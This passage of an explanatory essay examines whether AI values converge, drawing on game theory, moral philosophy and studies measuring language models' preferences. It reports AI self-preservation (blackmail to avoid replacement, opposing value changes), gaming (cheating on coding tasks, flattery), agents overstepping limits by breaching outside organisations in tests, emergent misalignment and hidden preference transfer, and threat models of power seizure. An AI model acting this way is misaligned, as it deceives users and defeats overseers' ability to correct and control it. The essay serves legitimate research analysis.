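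Competition could also end too early if an AI with a dull goal won quickly and prevented any rivals from arising. The essay treats this as the main difficulty, and replies that holding on to power forever would take great intelligence. This reply shows that the winner would need to stay intelligent, but not that it would come to value intelligence for its own sake.

In the comments, one reader objected that ants are hugely successful because they suit their surroundings, not because they are clever. If AIs can easily copy themselves and steal useful parts from one another, vast numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few sophisticated ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This reply works for ants but is weaker for small agents that evolve in hours. Another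 reader thought the conclusion meant only that very powerful minds won't have very dull goals, which has no bearing on whether they would be safe. A third expected a reflective AI to value its own survival above ours if the two conflicted. The author agreed that peaceful coexistence was unlikely.

Even if the essay is right, the values that AIs converge on needn't include concern for people. The essay lists findings that would count against it, such as self-modifying systems keeping arbitrary goals without drifting towards general capability.

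### What cooperation rewards

Life among other agents might produce values closer to ours, because an agent that cheats everyone soon has no partners. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. These are one player's points:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
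| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two players who care only about points both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3. Repetition changes this. Suppose that after every round there is a chance p of another one, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

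3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p),

while one who defects at once can expect

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p/(1 − p).

Multiplying both by 1 − p, we find that cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p, which means p ≥ 1/2. When p = 1/2, both are worth 6 points. When p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 14.

The threat of retaliation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating, however likely they are to meet again. Without the threat, the result no longer holds. If one player can't retaliate and has to go on cooperating, the other gets 5 in every round by defecting, or 5/(1 − p) in total, which is more than the 3/(1 − p) from cooperating for every value of p. When p is 0.9, exploitation yields 50 points and cooperation 30. The gain from exploiting a helpless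 partner grows as the players become more likely to meet again.

Players who cooperate for these reasons value cooperation only as a means. But evolution gave people feelings such as gratitude, loyalty and anger at cheats, so our ancestors didn't have to calculate the benefits of cooperating. These feelings work as final values, since people act on them even when they have nothing to gain or lose. Bostrom thinks intelligent aliens that evolved in societies might well have similar feelings, whereas AIs needn't have any of them.

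There is good evidence that humans everywhere approve of cooperation. In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting what others already possess. Of the 962 moral judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly, because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone.

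The 60 societies are all human, however, so they are not 60 independent origins of morality. Their members share ancestors, have a long childhood and depend on one another for food. Curry's team chose societies from different parts of the world, which makes it less likely that the societies copied these values from one another but doesn't remove their common inheritance. Societies can also approve of the same seven things but rank them differently, so a judge who has to choose between helping her cousin and treating a stranger fairly will get different advice in different places.

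In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin suggested that a cooperative species could have a morality very different from ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would, like worker bees, "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Darwin thought that such creatures would still have a conscience. Bees cooperate far more closely than we do, so a lack of cooperation can't explain the difference. Even if every social species developed a conscience that served its group, what its members felt obliged to do would depend on how they lived and bred.

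The philosopher Sharon Street uses cases like this to argue that our basic values are contingent in the same way. If selection had shaped us as it shaped bees, killing a brother might seem as plainly right to us as looking after a child does now.

According to a 2023 argument, competition between AIs will favour selfish ones. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. Natural selection needs variation, some resemblance between each version and the next, and differences in how fast versions spread. AIs meet all three conditions, because companies copy and modify the ones that do well. An AI that a company relies on so heavily in its daily work that nobody dares to switch it off will probably last longer than one that is easy to switch off. An AI that is willing to break the law but tries not to get caught has more options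 than one that never breaks it, and may earn its owner more.

According to this argument, the mechanisms that made humans kind to one another could work against us. Animals evolve to help their kin, but an AI's nearest kin would be other AIs. Animals also return favours, but people may have little to offer an AI that can do everything better. We would then be unable to retaliate if it stopped cooperating with us.

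This is a reason to expect selfishness only if nothing else does the selecting. Dog breeders selected for tameness, and dogs are now tamer than wolves. AI companies also have reasons to prefer systems that their customers like. According to the 2023 argument, being useful helps an AI to spread, but so does seeming useful. If people can't tell an honest assistant from a flatterer, selection won't favour the honest one and may favour the flatterer. How far cooperation shapes AIs' values therefore depends on how well people can detect bad behaviour and whether they can still punish it.

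### Whether reflection brings minds together

A bee-like person might come to doubt her duty if she thought about it long enough. Humans have changed their values by thinking, and sometimes many of them have ended up agreeing. One defender of reflective convergence proposes that a sizeable fraction of possible minds, including ours, would hold roughly the same values after extended reflection.

The evidence for convergence comes from how people regard their own and each other's thinking. We can often find arguments for our present views that would have persuaded our former selves. We tend to move towards the opinions of clever people who have thought hard about a question, more than they move towards ours. If somebody were about to be given control of the universe, we might worry less about her current opinions than about whether she would seriously try to work out what was right.

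There are three ways it could turn out:

- Individual: each person would end up with significantly different values, and the agreement we see now is a passing stage.
- Human-wide: many thoughtful people would end up agreeing, but because of peculiarities of our species that other minds needn't share.
- Wider: we would also agree with some alien minds, perhaps those that evolved in societies.

The same defender put the rough odds of these outcomes at 40, 15 and 45 per cent. The human-wide outcome got the lowest figure because it requires human minds to be specially close to one another compared with other minds. That figure seems too low, since we would expect such closeness in a species with shared ancestors, similar brains and similar childhoods. People's respect for one another's thinking also can't help us distinguish the human-wide outcome from the wider one, since all the thinkers are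 human. Some of their agreement may be conformity, because thoughtful people read the same books.

A "fraction of possible minds" also has no definite meaning without a measure on the space of minds. It would be clearer to ask about the minds that a particular process produces, such as evolution in large social groups.

Convergence might also be partial. A society that deeply values paperclips and another that values staples might both forbid theft on reflection, since people produce less when they have to guard their tools. But this reasoning wouldn't lead either society to prefer the other's product. Human morality could similarly include some rules that any society would work out and some final ends that not every society would arrive at. The two societies might also agree to share the world's steel equally, but that would be a compromise rather than a convergence of values, and it might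 not last if one of them became much stronger.

Whether to expect values to converge depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. On this view, careful thinkers agree for the same reason that careful accountants do, which is that there is a right answer to find. Street argues that realists face a dilemma, because evolution had a large influence on our values. If that influence had nothing to do with the moral truth, it would be an enormous coincidence if our values were close to correct. If it led us towards the truth, realists have to explain why seeing moral truths helped our ancestors to reproduce. A simpler explanation of why parents value their children's lives is that parents who did so left more descendants.

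A realist can reply that reasoning corrects the distorted values we started with. Evolution didn't select our ancestors for understanding quantum mechanics, yet people worked it out. Street answers that when we assess one value, we have to rely on others, and evolution influenced those too. The bee-like person might test her duty to kill her brothers against her other convictions about the good of the hive, and find that it fits them. Physicists can use experiments to correct misleading intuitions, but it is hard to say what could do the same in ethics.

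Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of our attitudes, but they can still expect values to converge if minds begin with similar enough concerns and reflect in similar enough ways. They would take this convergence as a fact about the minds, not as evidence of an independent moral truth. Realists can expect some minds never to converge, because a mind might be unable to discover the moral truth or might not care about it. So neither position settles what values AIs will have.

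To rely on reflection to make AIs safe, we would need three things to be true: that AIs can discover moral truths by reasoning, that acting on those truths would be good for humans, and that the AIs would act on them. If we gave each a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before it, the probability of all three would be only about 51 per cent. The second could be false, since an AI that concluded that it should maximise total pleasure might decide to replace us with something that feels more pleasure for the same energy.

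### Learning motives from human writing

Language models might share our values because they learned from us. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values together with human knowledge, because the people who wrote their training text drew on both. A model asked to continue "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly add something like "wrong". He says there is zero chance that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible will suggest human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

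Heylighen's examples show that a system can acquire knowledge and values together. They don't refute the thesis, which allows particular kinds of AI to have whatever values their training gives them. The examples also concern what a model writes. Human text includes murderers' confessions and villains' speeches, and a model has to be able to predict those too, so its skill at prediction doesn't determine which kind of character it will act as. Heylighen thinks that language models have no goals of their own and take them from the user's request. If he is right, a system trained further to pursue goals over long periods could turn out differently.

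In an online exchange from 2023, two AI researchers debated whether a powerful AI would have any kindness, by which they meant a willingness to use a small share of its resources to help weaker creatures get what they want. A very small share might be enough. The more hopeful researcher thought that humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to this, which for someone on £30,000 a year is 3p. He saw no good reason to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than that. Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent mind, and they turned out kind by this low standard. Human preferences are also a jumble, and the more varied an AI's preferences are, the more likely one of them is to be kind.

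Pessimists had listed many accidents that made humans kind, such as trading favours, living among allies, and using empathy to predict one another. The hopeful researcher drew the opposite conclusion from this list. If ten factors each made humans somewhat kinder, other minds would probably have ten different ones, and the total effect would tend to be similar. AIs have factors of their own, since they learn by imitating kind people and developers reward them for treating people well. But one pessimistic argument impressed him. Evolution shaped our motives before we were clever, whereas developers continue to train an AI as it becomes clever. If kindness lowers the AI's reward in training, it may not last.

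The other researcher replied that "helping weaker creatures get what they want" covers a vast range of motives, few of which would be good for us. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. Humans may not be kind in the required sense either. If we met a young alien civilisation, we would probably want to teach it about friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. The hopeful researcher answered that when ordinary people want to help someone and find that she hates the help, they try something else. That seems right about ordinary people, but it doesn't show that an AI would have the same habit, and a mind that learned from us could also pick up spite or a desire for power.

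Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took the pessimistic side in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book calls an advanced AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, 2025). It argues mainly by analogy with evolution. Nobody who knew only that natural selection favours leaving descendants could have predicted that humans would love ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails. Similarly, training rewards an AI for certain results, and we can't predict which motives it will develop to produce them.

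Barnett and his co-authors, whose company Mechanize works on automating jobs with AI, reply that evolution is a poor analogy for gradient descent. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent directly adjusts every weight in a network. They think gradient descent is more like how a child's brain learns, and a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

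The difference they point to does weaken the analogy. But the child also starts with a human brain, which evolution prepared to learn from other people. A crow raised in the same household would learn a good deal, but it wouldn't learn about interest. We can't tell from the example how much of the child's conscience came from the lessons and how much from the child's brain. Also, although developers control every weight, they can directly shape only what the network does in training, and many different motives could lead to the same behaviour there.

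The two sides also disagree about what models' bad behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users, and in a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was a person, so all of this is recognisably human.

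These cases don't favour alien drives over human ones, but some don't favour human drives either. When a model resorts to blackmail to avoid being replaced, it may be imitating people in stories, or it may have worked out that staying in use would serve some other goal, human or not. To tell these explanations apart, we would need situations in which they predict different actions. The history of powerful people also suggests that having human motives wouldn't make a powerful AI safe.

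Carlsmith takes a position between the two, in an essay written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. Evolution couldn't have made humans care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by honesty, helpfulness and harm early in pretraining, before developers try to shape its conduct. It might learn these concepts without caring about them, but learning them so early makes them more likely to become part of its motives. He also argues that anyone who treats a model's bad behaviour in a new situation as evidence that its motives are alien should treat good behaviour in one as some evidence that they aren't.

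Even so, he finds it quite plausible that current models have strange motives and that more powerful ones will too. He differs from Yudkowsky and Soares over how much this matters. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that if an AI is going to reshape the world according to its own long-term goals, even a small error in those goals could be disastrous. But developers could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people, seize power or resist being switched off. Such an AI would need a strong aversion to certain actions, but it wouldn't have to want the same future as we do.

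Carlsmith compares an AI with alien motives to an image classifier. A classifier may recognise cats differently from any person, and some specially altered pictures will fool it, but it can still be reliable enough for ordinary use. Similarly, an AI's reasons for refusing to seize power could be quite unlike a person's, as long as it refuses in every dangerous situation it meets. He recognises that the comparison is weak in one respect, because a classifier has no goal that its mistakes could serve. An AI with even a few long-term goals might look for a plan that gets round its own aversions. Strange motives would also make it harder for people to predict which plans the AI would accept. Carlsmith thinks the approach might work, but that it would be extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives to stop AIs cleverer than us from taking power. If people have to do so, he wants them to move quickly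 to something safer.

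## The measured values of language models

The debate about whether values converge no longer has to rely on arguments alone, because researchers can ask many language models to choose between the same options and check whether their answers become more alike as the models become more capable. Growing agreement would support convergence only if the answers reflect something stable and the agreement doesn't come from a common cause.

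### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed a model pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They labelled the two options A and B and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they put the options in both orders because a model with no clear preference often keeps picking the same letter. If it always answers "A", averaging over the two orders gives each option 50 per cent, which counts as indifference.

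They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model's answers favour it. In their statistical model, the utility varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit all the answers.

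Suppose a model prefers a 10 per cent fall in global poverty to a kayak in 84 per cent of its answers, and a kayak to $10 in 69 per cent. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every outcome has a variance of 1/2, so that the square root is 1. Since Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(0.5) = 0.69, the utility of the fall in poverty is 1 higher than the kayak's, which is 0.5 higher than that of the $10. The fall in poverty is therefore 1.5 above the $10, and the model should prefer it in Φ(1.5), or 93 per cent, of its answers. If it does, a single scale fits all three pairs. If it usually picks the $10 instead, its preferences are circular, and no set of utilities can fit them.

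To compare this model with another, we can subtract each model's average utility from its list:

| Outcome | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty falls by 10 per cent | 0.83 | 1 |
| You receive a kayak | −0.17 | −1 |
| You receive $10 | −0.67 | 0 |

The correlation is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths (the square roots of their sums of squares). Here it is 1/(1.08 × 1.41), or about 0.65. Both models rank the fall in poverty first, but they rank the kayak and the $10 differently.

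### More consistent and more alike

Mazeika and colleagues report results for 18 models with public weights and 5 proprietary ones, though their appendix lists more. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. More capable models had clearer preferences, and a single scale of utilities fitted their answers better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with a quarter if each pair were decided at random. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

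More capable models also tended to have more similar utilities, and the spread among models of similar capability shrank as capability rose. More capable models were more strongly opposed to AIs gaining power by coercion and to having their own values changed. Opposing changes to its values would be useful to an agent with almost any goal, so agreement on this is poor evidence of shared final values.

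Measured utilities may become more similar partly because models become more consistent. If weak models answer partly at random, the noise in their measured utilities makes them look less alike. Suppose the underlying utilities of any two models have a correlation of 0.8. If half of the variation in each weak model's measured utilities is noise, two weak models will have a measured correlation of 0.4. If only 5 per cent is noise in strong models, two strong models will have a measured correlation of 0.76. Measured similarity would then nearly double even though the models' values were no more alike. Researchers could check this by correcting each correlation for the consistency of both models' answers.

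Some of the agreement is also unsurprising, since almost any chatbot trained to be helpful will prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid strike. Two models could agree on hundreds of such comparisons and still disagree about most of the choices people argue over, much as image networks and language models agree on broad categories but not on the details within them.

### Answers that change with the question

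Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such answers reveal stable values. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had already answered, and changed only the order of the options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, changes such as reversing the options often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

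Khan and colleagues also tested the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with no neutral point, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

That result doesn't prove the model is impartial. Post-training may have taught GPT-4o to avoid ranking nationalities when it can, which would hide a real leaning. Or the forced choice may create a leaning that affects nothing else the model does. To decide between these explanations, we would need to see how the model divides something between people of different nationalities when nobody has asked for its opinion.

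Mazeika and colleagues ran their own checks on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and put the questions after long stretches of computer code. The utilities stayed highly correlated across all these changes. But none of the checks added a neutral option, and a correlation across many varied outcomes can stay high even when a few contested comparisons change. The broad ranking of outcomes therefore seems fairly secure, at least for these two models, but the exchange rates between nationalities don't.

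The survey also gave little sign that models have adopted the values of any particular country. Khan's team asked models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries would. Even with the better of two kinds of prompt, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another.

### Similar answers and different priorities

Models also give similar answers to open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected answers to 100 such requests from more than 70 models and analysed 25 of the models in detail. The average similarity between different models' answers, measured by comparing their embeddings, ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word, and most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

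Jiang and colleagues give as a baseline that answers to *different* requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, since any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of those pairs had a similarity above about 0.7. Answers from the least similar models in the original study are therefore roughly as alike as answers that give different ideas on one topic, while answers from the most similar models are clearly more alike.

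Some of the effect remains despite this criticism. In one of the original tests, 61 per cent of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors, a river appeared in 90 per cent of the answers from 43 of the original models. But people have likened time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a reliable sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer's group tried to collect one, but suspected most contributions came from language models.

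Agreement on a metaphor shows little about what a model would do when two good aims conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. The team took 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph, without caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs. The model has to choose between doing as the user asks and serving the business well.

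Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 220,000 led at least two models to disagree significantly, and over 70,000 led to disagreement among most of the models. Many of the differences were between developers. Claude models more often put ethical responsibility first, OpenAI's models favoured efficiency, and Gemini and Grok tended to favour emotional depth. When a bereaved user asked for a letter in the voice of a dead father, three Claude models declined, unlike most of the others.

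These figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the team designed the requests to provoke disagreement. The team also used Claude models for the list of values, most of the requests and the scoring, and this may have affected the differences they found. The results are still compatible with those of Mazeika's team. For example, two models that agree on all of 90 easy choices and half of 10 hard ones agree 95 per cent of the time overall.

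### Where the similarity comes from

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models' utilities converge because their pretraining data overlap. But the models they list are all chat models, which have also been through post-training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. A better comparison would include each model as it was before post-training.

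One experiment suggests that pretraining doesn't fully explain why different models have similar utilities. In it, Llama 3.3 70B answered as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation between its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump was only 0.13. The weights were the same each time, so a model with the same training can express very different values depending on the character it plays. Post-training gives a model its usual character, and if developers all aim for a polite, helpful assistant, their models may have similar utilities for that reason alone.

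A fairly small amount of further training can also change the answers. Mazeika's team simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model answer as people with profiles drawn from American census data. They then trained a smaller Llama model on about 10,000 of the assembly's choices. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

Human raters and reward models could also make language models more alike during post-training. Developers often train a reward model to predict human ratings, then use its scores to train the language model. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models' scores matched the human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality or the raters disagreed. If people like five answers equally but a reward model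 scores one higher, training will favour that one. This could explain why a single model repeats itself. It would explain similarity between models only if different developers' reward models gave higher scores to the same answers, which these results don't show.

Written principles are another possible common cause, though sharing them doesn't guarantee agreement. Five OpenAI models with the same published specification still disagreed strongly on tens of thousands of the requests in the stress tests. In a sample of these requests, three judge models found that all five answers complied with the specification only 18 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for randomly chosen requests. Some of the specification's principles conflict. For example, a model that assumes a user has good intentions may give out risky information, but refusing may mean treating an honest researcher as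 a suspect. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues think that where the specification gives no clear answer, the rest of a model's training determines its response. They can't tell how much of the difference between developers comes from the specifications, the other post-training data or the pretraining data.

Models may also learn from one another. Jiang and colleagues list contamination from machine-written text as one possible reason for the similarities they found. If a developer trains a model on another model's conversations, the new model can pick up the priorities displayed in them, even if the two models share no ancestor.

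Language models can also pass on preferences through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on these numbers, which contained no references to cats. The student sometimes came to favour cats too, and even wrote in a cat-like style. This may be because the two models had the same starting point, so a change to the weights that makes the student imitate the teacher's numbers may also bring it closer to the teacher in other ways.

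This matters for convergence because one model might pass a value to a related model even if developers remove every visible sign of it from the training data. If two related models share an unusual preference, that preference may therefore have arisen only once. However, the paper argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. If so, hidden copying may be rare when developers train all of a model's weights. Researchers have seen the effect in several open models and in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but the argument is hard to check for the two GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

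### How easily the values change

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure computer code also made it behave badly in ways unrelated to coding. It sometimes claimed, for example, that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model's values were not hard to dislodge, though we might expect them to be if capable models had settled on those values because they suit any capable mind.

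Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that models given such training do worse on some test questions than on others. A model's internal activity before the fine-tuning partly predicted which questions these would be. The fine-tuning also shifted the model's activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions. These results suggest that what the model learned about bad code extended beyond code, and that the original model was already more vulnerable on some questions than on others.

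A value can therefore be common to every leading model and still depend on how developers happen to train them. If all developers stopped rewarding honesty, or if one fine-tuned a model carelessly, agreement among today's models would give us little reason to expect the resulting models to be honest.

But the fact that training can remove a value doesn't show that the value would have disappeared by itself. A better test would be whether values have basins, as the shared shape of sharks and dolphins does. Researchers could damage a model's values by narrow fine-tuning, then train it on ordinary tasks that neither reward nor punish those values. If the old values came back in models from several developers, that would be evidence that something about capable minds, or at least about these networks, favours them. If they stayed damaged, the values would seem to depend on developers continuing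 to reinforce them.

### What models say and what they do

Most of this evidence is about stated values. Even in the question about the painting, the model only names a choice, with no consequences for itself. Khan and colleagues came closer to real decisions with a simulated hiring task, in which models rated job applicants' cover letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two versions with opposite cultural outlooks, such as individualist and collectivist. The ratings again depended on the set-up, as asking models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions tested. So testing decisions instead of opinions doesn't by itself produce a stable measure.

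The values that models act on can also look alike because the models are in similar situations. In July 2026, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in misconfigured tests. Both companies had given their agents hacking tasks, so the similar conduct may reflect the tests rather than a shared value.

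As with fairness, a better test is a choice in which the agent must give something up to act on the value. An agent whose stated values include honesty might have to choose whether to report its own mistake and lose a reward or keep quiet and collect it. Researchers would need to vary the size of the reward, the agent's task and whether anyone appears to be watching. If two models gave up similar amounts of reward for honesty across all these conditions, that would be much better evidence of a shared value than similar answers to a questionnaire.

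### A study that could separate the causes

A decisive study would train its own models, because commercial ones differ in too many ways at once. It would use text written before chatbots were common, so that no model could learn from another's output, and would change one likely cause of agreement at a time.

| What differs between the models | What it would mean if their values then differed |
|---|---|
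| Pretraining text, such as writing from different languages or centuries | Shared text helps make today's models alike |
| Raters and written principles | Shared post-training does |
| Whether some models also train on another model's output | Copying does |
| Random starting weights only | The values depend partly on chance |

Each combination of pretraining text and post-training would need models of several sizes, since the claim is that values converge as capability rises. Suppose that, among the largest models, the correlation between utilities was 0.9 for models with the same post-training but different pretraining text, and 0.3 for models with the same text but different post-training. Most of the agreement would then come from post-training. If the correlation were 0.9 in both cases, and also between models that shared neither, the case for convergence would be much stronger. The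 study would have to offer neutral options, vary the wording, correct for noise, and ask people the same questions for comparison.

Even then, every model would have learned from human writing, so the agreement might only show that human values are easy to learn. To rule that out, researchers would need agents that became capable without any human data, perhaps by competing and cooperating with one another in simulated worlds. Such agents couldn't fill in a questionnaire, so researchers would have to infer their values from the trade-offs they made.
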